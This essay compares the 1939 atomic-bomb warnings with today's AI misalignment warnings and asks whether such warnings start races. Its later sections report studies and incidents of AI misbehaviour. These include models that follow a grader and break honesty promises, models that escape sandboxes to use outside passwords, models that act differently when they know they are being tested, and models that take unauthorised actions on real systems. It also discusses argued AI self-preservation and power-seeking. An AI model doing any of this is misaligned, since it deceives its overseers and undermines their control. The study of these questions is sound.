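# Warning about an enemy's weapon versus warning about a technology's own danger

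## The two warnings and the argument that they differ

People who warn of a dangerous new technology may mean that an enemy might get it first and use it (a rival warning), or that it will harm whoever builds it (an intrinsic-danger warning). Physicists gave the American president a rival warning about the atomic bomb in 1939, and the United States went on to build the bomb. Many AI researchers now give intrinsic-danger warnings about artificial intelligence, and some critics say that these too have sped up the work the researchers feared. The usual defence is that the two kinds of warning differ so much that the 1939 case has no bearing on AI.

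### Fission and the letter of 1939

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. This is fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. The new neutrons can split other nuclei, and if enough of them do, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Power stations use a slow, steady chain reaction to produce energy, while a bomb explodes because its chain reaction is very fast.

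Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, saw the military implications early but doubted he had the connections to be heard in Washington. According to EBSCO's reference article *Albert Einstein's Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, he travelled to Long Island to enlist Albert Einstein, a former colleague in Germany, and then found an economist who knew President Franklin Roosevelt and would carry a letter to him. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) told the president that uranium might make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. Roosevelt received the letter that October and ordered action. The effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

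### Misalignment, superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as still only a theoretical possibility.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing in goals by hand, and Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The reward may be a poor measure of what people want, so the system finds unintended ways of collecting it. Or the system may behave as its trainers wish for reasons they cannot see, since many different goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour only afterwards. A misaligned system could harm people without any ill will,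 simply by using up resources they need.

The outcome people fear from this is loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop the system any longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more systems operating "outside of anyone's control", with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. It would require three things together: systems able to undermine human control, a propensity in them to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment affects the propensity. A misaligned system that people can still switch off is a minor problem, and experts disagree about how likely anything worse is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction. It could instead leave humanity permanently marginalized.

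### Why people set AI beside 1939

The suspicion that AI warnings fed an AI race comes partly from inside the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as a competent person.) *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, an essay that quotes the remark, suggests that gifted engineers hear AI could end the world, conclude that the problem is fascinating, that a race is on, or that someone will build it anyway, and start working on it. An opinion piece in Salon (2024) makes the same charge against "AI doomers" in general, and the journalist Gregory writes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried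 about safety became the ones accelerating AI. This evidence is weak, since Altman may have been teasing and the essay opens with an admission that its facts may not add up to a true picture.

The 1939 letter comes up in the dispute because writers on AI often draw on nuclear history. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, starts with Szilárd and Einstein. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that study nuclear history expressly for lessons about governing AI. Some concern the early development of the technology, and others concern international strategy, treaties and institutions, or domestic safety regulation. Several look closely at 1938 to 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but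 nobody had one. Many researchers see superintelligence in roughly the same position today.

The scholars in the review broadly agree on how nuclear technology and AI are alike. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, could transform societies, have peaceful and military uses, and matter to the balance of power. Most importantly, both could do harm on a global scale. The scholars also agree on how the technologies differ. AI is software and hard to monitor, it advances faster, private companies lead the work, and the world has no shared view of its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

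That list does not include the difference on which the defence of AI warnings rests, that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might not stay under its owner's command. Hatz's method may partly explain the omission. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so she would have passed over a writer who dismisses the analogy in a paragraph. She also reports that earlier studies dwelt on the 1940s and on existential fears, while more recent ones often treat AI as a strategic asset and draw on deterrence or arms control. She tentatively attributes this shift to the speed of AI's development.

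### The argument in five steps

Put together from its various advocates, the defence of AI warnings runs like this:

1. In the 1939 warning, the danger lay in a rival's possession of the bomb.
2. The fitting reply to such a warning is to build first.
3. In a misalignment warning, the danger lies in the thing built, whoever builds it.
4. The fitting reply to a misalignment warning is to hold back.
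5. So the events of 1939 do not show that AI warnings start races.

In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast AI with nuclear weapons. They write that a country that builds a nuclear weapon owns it, and its scientists need not fear that the weapon will make plans of its own. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in Time in May 2023 that one side in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to win, but with AI the winner may be the AI, so rushing can be the losing move. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because another, Bob, might sprint less carefully.

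Even in 1939, the claim that a warning about a rival's weapon calls for building it first needed further assumptions. Another response is to keep materials or knowledge from the rival. Szilárd urged his fellow physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Building first becomes the natural response when the rival seems able to proceed and nothing else seems likely to stop him.

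A misalignment warning counts in favour of restraint but does not settle the matter. If a rival will build the dangerous technology regardless, one side's restraint does not keep that side safe, and the best course depends on how the two sides' choices interact. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that informed states would rather hold back as long as others do. Rendall and colleagues recount that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shared the fear of misalignment but argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, because a healthy lead would give it time to work on alignment.

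### What a warning justifies and what it causes

Even if the first four steps are all true, the conclusion is ambiguous. "AI warnings start races" is a claim about causes, while the statements about fitting replies concern reasons, meaning what a sensible hearer should do on believing the warning. A warning can cause people to do what it gives them reason not to do. For example, a health office that warns of an unusually strong batch of heroin gives every user a reason to avoid it, but the warning may also lead some users to look for it.

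The conclusion follows if it means only that the 1939 case gives no reason to think misalignment warnings *justify* a race. If it means instead that the case can't help predict what such warnings *cause*, the argument needs another premise, that people who hear a warning mostly do what it gives them reason to do. None of the first four steps supports that premise, and the critics deny it.

Defenders could reach their conclusion more cheaply by pointing out that one precedent shows little about anything. Hatz cites other scholars of the period on just this problem: history supplies no counterfactuals, and the nuclear case is a sample of one. Nobody can rerun the autumn of 1939 without the letter. So critics who rest their case on the precedent alone overreach, even if the two warnings are alike. The trouble for the defenders is that this wins them very little, because misalignment warnings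 could have fed an AI race by a route of their own, with no parallel in 1939 at all. (If they did, it would not follow that the warnings were false.)

A warning about misalignment is most likely to be heard as a warning about a rival because it claims that the system will be very powerful. Anyone who warns of catastrophe from misalignment has to make that claim, since a weak system with the wrong goals would not be frightening. Fortune (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the winner of the race might cause human extinction "because we have no idea how to control systems more intelligent than ourselves". A hearer who believes such systems are coming but dismisses the problem of control has in effect been warned that somebody will own a mind far more capable than any other, and that the owner should be their own side.

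Katzke and Futerman argue from the advantage to the danger. If superintelligence would give its holder a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, then a state that lost control of it would face something stronger than any army. They offer this as a reason not to race. An official could reverse the inference and conclude that if superintelligence could overpower everyone, whoever commands it could overpower everyone else. This assumes that somebody can command it, which the warning denies, but an official who trusts his own engineers may not notice the assumption. A race could begin even if few people reason this way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that one state's decision to race may persuade its opponent to race as well, so that believing there is a race can start one.

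Defenders can reply that these listeners acted on the claim that the technology is powerful, which they could have learned elsewhere. Companies advertise what their systems can do, and investors can try them out. On this view, commercial incentives would have led to the race with or without the warnings. This is a serious reply, but it depends on what would have happened without the warnings, so it needs evidence as much as the critics' account does.

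### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for the defence would be that hearing a misalignment warning makes people less willing to let their own side press ahead, or that a government or company believed such a warning and slowed down. Evidence that the warning makes people more willing to press ahead would help the critics, as would records in which someone who decided to build the technology cites the warning as a reason. Random assignment matters a good deal in studies of audiences, because people who already worry about AI differ from everyone else in many other ways.

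For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. They expected people who saw AI as risky to be less favourable to these uses, but those people were more favourable. They suggest that some respondents think in terms of strategic necessity, as the critics would predict. Yet nobody in the survey received a warning, and a person who thinks AI is powerful may rate it both risky and useful to an army without either opinion having led to the other. The survey also asked about the risks of AI in general, of which loss of control is only one.

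An older experiment did assign its messages at random, and its result leans the other way. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told every American respondent that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them a short article. Agreement that the country should invest more in military AI fell by 27% among those whose article said the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China made little difference, perhaps because the opening statement had already warned everyone about a rival. But an article that made the same point about war and quoted Stephen Hawking also made little difference, so the effect looks fragile. Both warnings about catastrophe also concerned war between states rather than a machine that nobody can stop.

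Misalignment warnings may also do little to move most people in any direction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group. Theorists disagree about how governments would act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which even a limited AI disaster would barely slow the players and might speed them up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

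Public surveys can only partly answer the question, because voters do not decide what a laboratory trains next. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But a few founders, investors and officials who interpret a misalignment warning as news about rivals would be enough to start a race, and a national poll provides almost no information about them. Evidence about this group has to come from what they wrote and did when they made their choices.

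## What the 1939 warning said and why it called for a bomb

The defence of AI warnings begins with the claims that the danger in 1939 was a rival having the bomb and that the right response was to build one first. Both claims are fairly accurate, but the letter to Roosevelt is poor evidence for them because it barely mentions Germany and does not ask for a bomb. The full argument, that the Allies needed a bomb because Germany might build one, comes from a memorandum that two physicists in England wrote seven months later.

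### The letter of 2 August 1939

Szilárd did much of the drafting of the letter, which runs to fewer than 500 words, and Einstein signed it. Einstein begins with energy. Based on recent work by Szilárd and Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist in New York, he expects that uranium may soon become an important source of power. He writes that the situation seems to call for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action" from the government. He then reports that physicists will almost certainly be able to start a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, which would produce vast amounts of power and new elements resembling radium. He turns to bombs only after this, and considers them conceivable but "much less certain". One bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port and some of the land around it, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

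His requests are modest, and granting them all would have given the president some ore and a better-funded physics experiment. He explains that American uranium ore is poor, while Canada and the former Czechoslovakia have some good ore and the Belgian Congo is the most important source. He suggests that the president choose somebody he trusts, perhaps without an official post, to keep in touch with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed and pay particular attention to the supply of ore. He would also speed up the experiments, which depended on university budgets, by finding private donors and perhaps industrial laboratories with the right equipment.

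Einstein discusses Germany's conduct in the last two sentences of the letter, about 65 words. He reports that Germany has halted sales of Czechoslovak uranium and suggests this may be because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, works at a Berlin institute where scientists are repeating some of the American research. He does not write that Germany is building a bomb, and he leaves the president to work out why the two facts matter.

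Szilárd, by contrast, thought the halt in sales could mean only that Germany was developing an atomic bomb, according to the historian Michael Stoff in *The "Einstein Letter"*. But his own proposals suggest a reason for doubt. *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (Szilárd, 1939), which went to the president with the letter, recommended bringing a large stock of Congo ore to America under the pretext that the buyers wanted its radium for medicine. This was plausible because the ore contains both uranium and radium. A government that stopped selling the ore might therefore have done so because of the radium.

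Neither document mentions any danger to a country that builds the bomb. Szilárd comes closest when he remarks that anyone flying an aeroplane on radioactive fuel would need heavy lead shielding.

Szilárd was also still trying to keep the weapon from Germany by other means. The letter grew out of a draft to the Belgian ambassador about Congo uranium, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). In his memorandum, Szilárd added that physicists should stop publishing if experiments showed that fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, since bombs would then be easy to make. He had first tried to get physicists to stop publishing in March, but failed because certain French laboratories would not join.

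### How Roosevelt summed it up

Alexander Sachs, the economist who carried the letter, saw Roosevelt on 11 October 1939, six weeks into the war. Accounts of the meeting differ. The Library of Congress (2020) says he read the letter aloud and added his own comments about the danger of such research in German hands. In the Nuclear Museum's version, he instead gave his own summary, which began with power and medicine and ended with bombs. Roosevelt then replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." Sachs said "Precisely", and the president called in an aide and told him this required action.

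The line is famous, but it rests on Sachs's word, and most readers know it from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Sachs was proud of his part and believed that no scientist could have persuaded the president. The documents from the time are less dramatic. Eight days after the meeting, Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, thanked Einstein and told him that a board would investigate "the possibilities of your suggestion regarding the element of uranium". He mentioned neither bombs nor Germany. In May 1940, just after the German invasion of Belgium, Sachs reminded Roosevelt that America might lose access to the Congo's uranium, a danger Sachs had raised in his own October letter.

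Even so, the remark probably gets the gist right. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but persuaded over breakfast the next morning. In its account, he was unwilling to let Hitler be the only one with such bombs. The physicists had the same fear, and the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter* (2011) traces the letter to a meeting that summer about a possible German weapon. So Roosevelt understood the letter's point, although most of the text was about ore and energy. He needed Sachs's help, and the war had made the German threat much easier to see than it had been in August.

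The immediate results were small. A committee on uranium recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014), a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that the bomb might well have arrived at about the same time without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. He credits the British with the decisive push. Their committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought, and in 1941 they sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure the Americans understood this.

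### The argument for a counter-threat

The British optimism began with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham. Earlier discussions had mostly concerned ordinary uranium. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium 238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going. Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen if someone separated out the rare form, uranium 235, and used it nearly pure.

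A lump of uranium 235 explodes only above a critical size, at which the fissions inside it produce neutrons as fast as neutrons escape through its surface. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical radius was 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They put that distance at 2.6 centimetres, which gave a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of 600 grams, a little over a pound. A five-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. A typical bomb of the Second World War weighed 500 pounds, including its casing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

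A 1994 note in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* explains that Frisch and Peierls used a figure for how readily neutrons split uranium 235 nuclei that was about three times too high. Neutrons therefore travel three times as far as they thought before splitting a nucleus, so the critical radius is three times as large and the mass, which grows with the cube of the radius, is about thirty times as large. The error made the matter look more urgent than it was. The two men imagined a plant of 100,000 separating tubes producing 100 grams a day, which would yield a one-kilogram bomb in ten days, but thirty kilograms would take most of a year.

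The part of the memorandum written for non-scientists contains the argument that people usually attribute to the 1939 letter. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A bomb of this kind is possible.
2. Germany may be building one.
3. No shelter would protect people against it on a large scale.
4. The best protection left is therefore the threat of replying with a similar bomb.
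5. Production takes months at best, so a country that waits for proof of a German bomb will start too late.
6. Britain should therefore start at once, even if it never means to attack with the bomb.

This is a better argument than "they might get it, so we must get it first", because it does not strictly require Britain to be first. A counter-threat works if Britain has a bomb by the time Germany is ready to use one, and being slightly behind would matter only if Germany could win the war in the interval. The authors also did not want the bomb for its own sake. They expected it to kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use.

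They admitted that the evidence for the second step was slight, and they had no information that anyone else had had the idea. They thought a German bomb "quite conceivable" because all the relevant theory was in print, but they also thought it quite possible that no German had noticed, so they urged strict secrecy. They listed clues for British intelligence to look for, such as uranium purchases abroad and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best method of separation. But because of the fifth step, a lack of clues would offer little reassurance. A separation plant could be too small to attract attention, and by the time the evidence was clear it would be too late. An argument of this kind can start a programme on a mere possibility, and it includes no criterion for stopping one.

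The fourth step is the one that fails if the weapon also threatens its owner. It depends on an unstated assumption, that a bomb in British hands makes Britain safer. Frisch and Peierls had good grounds for this, because they had considered the risk of an accident and found an answer in the physics. Uranium below the critical size is "absolutely safe", so the makers could build the bomb in two parts and keep them a few inches apart until they wanted an explosion. Britain could own the weapon for years and come to no harm from it. (The bomb was not wholly free of danger to its makers, since some physicists later worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.)

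Now suppose the weapon cannot be stored in two harmless halves and may turn on whoever has it. The first three steps can still be true. The enemy may be building it, and there may be no shelter. But a country that builds its own copy now faces an additional danger at home, which it has to weigh against the one it hoped to remove. A counter-threat also works only on someone who can be frightened. A British bomb would have given Hitler a reason not to use a German one, but it could have done nothing about a German weapon that had escaped his control. So the order to start at once no longer follows from the first three steps. It might still be right, depending on how large the dangers are and what the rival does, but it would need a different argument.

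### Germany stopped and America went on

Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, gives three reasons in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Citing the historian Adam Tooze, Belfield adds that other weapons needed the same materials and workers. Finally, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. German research continued with little government support and, according to the Nuclear Museum, never came remotely close to a bomb.

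That same summer Roosevelt approved full-scale production. A year later his chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told him that the Americans did not really know how far the Germans had got and still feared being behind. Nobody in Washington knew that the second step of the argument had by then been false for a year, at least as a claim about any serious German effort.

The purpose of the bomb had begun to shift before Germany was beaten. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that, "after mature consideration", they might use it against the Japanese. In April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, explained its purpose to the Secretary of War without mentioning a German bomb. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) expected the weapon to win the war sooner and save American lives. He added that if the United States kept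 its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and world peace more likely.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, held to the original argument for the bomb. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, he joined in 1944 because he believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. According to The Independent, he heard an American general at Los Alamos remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed a little longer in case the Germans found a shortcut. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he resigned as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up long before. According to the interview summary, however, he left once he saw that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. Either way, an Allied bomb no longer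 had anything to deter in Europe. The authorities told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds when the German threat faded. A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that Rotblat had no special access and acted on information that others at Los Alamos also had. Belfield answers that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it. He compares it to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had become large enough to have its own lobby and a stake in how leaders saw the threat.

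Defenders of AI warnings need the premise that people mostly do what a warning gives them reason to do. The 1939 warning is supposed to be the clearest example of a warning about a rival, and people did act on it when it gave them a reason to build the bomb. But when that reason lapsed, only one man left the project. The others may have had good reasons to stay, since the war with Japan was not over and many expected trouble with the Soviet Union, but those were new reasons that did not come from the warning.

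### Whether the race was a mistake

Belfield concludes that the scientists had no rival to race against, because neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious bomb programme during the war. The Manhattan Project therefore deterred nobody, and its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. In its most expensive year it cost 0.4 per cent of American national income, which he thinks Congress would have been reluctant to spend in peacetime. He suggests that the chances of international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

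He finds the same pattern in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. A secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

The figure of a decade is a guess, and it assumes that American leaders would not have made the effort unless scientists had pressed them. Wellerstein doubts the importance of Einstein in particular, so his account need not contradict this. Belfield himself accepts that little happened in America until the British intervened in 1941, and the British were also acting on the work of scientists. If scientists persuaded the United States to build the bomb, the 1940 memorandum deserves more of the credit or blame than the 1939 letter.

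Another commenter objects that Belfield is judging with hindsight. Nobody in 1939 could see Germany's intentions, and a murderous regime might have ended up with the only atomic bombs. The commenter argues that scepticism is not obviously the right response when an error could be that disastrous. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and the ore sales had stopped. Belfield's essay already grants that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to support a project to deter Hitler. Einstein's regrets also fit this view. He later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to make one, and, according to The JC's *On this day the Einstein Szilard letter*, that the German danger had given him "some justification".

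The scientists made a reasonable bet on a belief that turned out to be false. The Allies' conduct after 1942 is harder to defend. Accurate information about Germany had become very valuable, but they went a long time without it, and it changed almost nothing when it came. Belfield sensibly advises making sure that a rival really is racing before joining in, but his two chosen cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong. He himself mentions an error in the other direction. American experts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one four years after Hiroshima. When a reader complained about his selection of cases, he replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and had made no claim about which mistake was more common.

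Belfield wrote the essay with AI in mind. He fears that people who warn about misalignment will one day write a letter like the one to Roosevelt, though he does not argue that the misalignment warning itself resembles that letter. They may become convinced that a careless or hostile rival, most likely China, is close to AGI, and urge their own government to get there first. One reader thought these conditions were stricter than necessary, because if the main danger is an accident, the rival need not be hostile, and believing that a rival exists is enough.

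## What a misalignment warning says and where it puts the danger

Belfield's imagined letter would mix a fear of misaligned AI with a fear of China, but defenders of AI warnings keep the two apart. Their third premise is that in a misalignment warning the danger lies in the technology itself, whoever builds it. Whether that is true depends on what people who give such warnings claim. They make four claims: AI will become extremely powerful, its makers cannot yet give it goals they can rely on, the harm would reach the makers, and it makes no difference which country the makers come from. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

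### How powerful the systems are

The claim about power has the best evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Fable is the public version of the model, and Mythos is the same model with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, mainly for organisations Anthropic has vetted. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Mythos rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities.

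None of this amounts to superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work and that it cites research of only shallow relevance. But people who warn about misalignment mostly have later systems in mind. They expect AI to speed up its own improvement, because each system helps engineers build the next. Rendall and colleagues think this may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

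METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic still did not treat the model as having crossed its threshold for this kind of risk. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite argue that the world may change much more slowly than the research does, because even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

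### Whether anyone can set their goals

Frisch and Peierls knew what a lump of uranium would do below its critical size, but AI developers don't know their models this well, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, if an automated grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to serve them behaves the same as one that aims only for a high score.

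Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, took two copies of one model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain habit, say double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the basic measure is:

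R (grader wants double, leaders want single) − R (grader wants single, leaders want double)

A model scores above zero if it follows the grader, below zero if it follows the leaders, and about zero if it ignores both. Both parties have to appear in the documents, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too. To check the measure, the team built three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

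They then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. On coding style, the versions sided with the grader more and more as the run went on. When the team set users against leaders instead, little changed. In a higher-stakes test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78.

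This is good evidence that models do not simply acquire the goals their developers want. Someone who saw the late version keep its promise 91 per cent of the time might have called it honest, without knowing that a different belief about the grader would reverse its behaviour. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI's customers never used these versions, the tests covered only coding, and some models recognised similar tests and answered as they thought a grader would like. Trying to please a grader is also very different from seizing power. Højmark and colleagues' concern about what such a model would do with no grader present, or with a chance to take over the scoring, is a forecast.

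Released models go through safety training, and their recent results look better. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and checked whether it would use files or passwords from outside. According to Pogorelec, it did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce a bad behaviour once they notice it.

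However, the model may have known it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) looks at a separate set of audits in which investigators examined signals inside the model as well as its answers. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they connected an internal recognition of being tested to a definite choice the model made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes the model more careful, part of the improvement in the sandbox could be due to the model behaving cautiously because it knew it was being observed.

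The record outside such controlled tests is mixed. After models under evaluation took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

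Anthropic still thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training that the current models had, and the results of alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent. However, a model that recognises tests would weaken at least two of them at once, the record of past models and the current test results. Anthropic lists unnoticed test awareness among the limits of its case.

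Falling failure rates would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), whose *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI companies with NASA after a cabin fire killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, traced the fire to a probable cause in the wiring and built a new craft that worked on fifteen of its next sixteen missions. An AI company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. The comparison was fairer when they wrote it in August 2025 than it is today, because investigators can now connect a signal inside a model to a particular choice. That is a start on diagnosis, but they are still nowhere near finding the underlying fault.

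### Why the harm would reach the makers

Rendall and colleagues argue that bad goals become dangerous when a system also gathers power and keeps itself running. A capable enough system has a reason to do both, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because more resources and influence usually help it achieve its goals, and it can't achieve them once somebody has switched it off. It might copy itself to other computers or talk its keepers out of unplugging it. Expecting to control a superintelligence that was determined to resist, they write, would be like expecting small children to control an adult.

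This reasoning concerns machines that do not exist, and tests on current models provide only indirect evidence about it. Researchers take it seriously but disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar's review of the evidence from the same year found little reason to be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine.

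Decisive evidence may not come in time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any system weak enough for people to stop will do only limited damage, which others can dismiss as a laboratory curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right, but their reasoning should make a reader a little wary, because Frisch and Peierls also argued against waiting for proof. Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to start at once, while Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop, but in both cases the people who act on the warning have no obvious way to learn that it was mistaken.

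The makers would not necessarily suffer more than anyone else. If a company in California lost control of a superintelligence, having had no part in building it would not protect an engineer in Beijing. This is why restraint can be hard even for a government that believes the whole warning.

The argument applies in every country, since a grader in Shanghai can reward the wrong thing as easily as one in San Francisco. But Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's models and Anthropic tested its own, so extending the argument to Chinese models is an inference, though a reasonable one, from similar training methods. Even if every country faces the same problem, some developers may handle it better than others. Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, and if that improvement is real, a developer's care makes a difference. People who think their own side is more careful can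 then argue that it should lead.

One way to check where a warning puts the danger is to ask whether it would still have force if every rival gave up. The argument for a British bomb would have failed, since there would have been nobody to deter. A misalignment warning would keep some of its force, because whoever was still building could lose control of the result. The third premise is true of any warning that would still have force without rivals.

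### People who race and reasons to race

Grace argues in a 2023 Time article, the source of the thin ice image, that AI is not an arms race. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains on the other, but whichever stops will lose. She thinks whether rushing is the losing move with AI depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, whether one developer's precautions protect everybody, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She also points out that most people can be indifferent to whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved are not, and talk of an arms race encourages them to pursue their own interests at everyone's risk. Even when the incentives do push everyone into a harmful race, people can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them.

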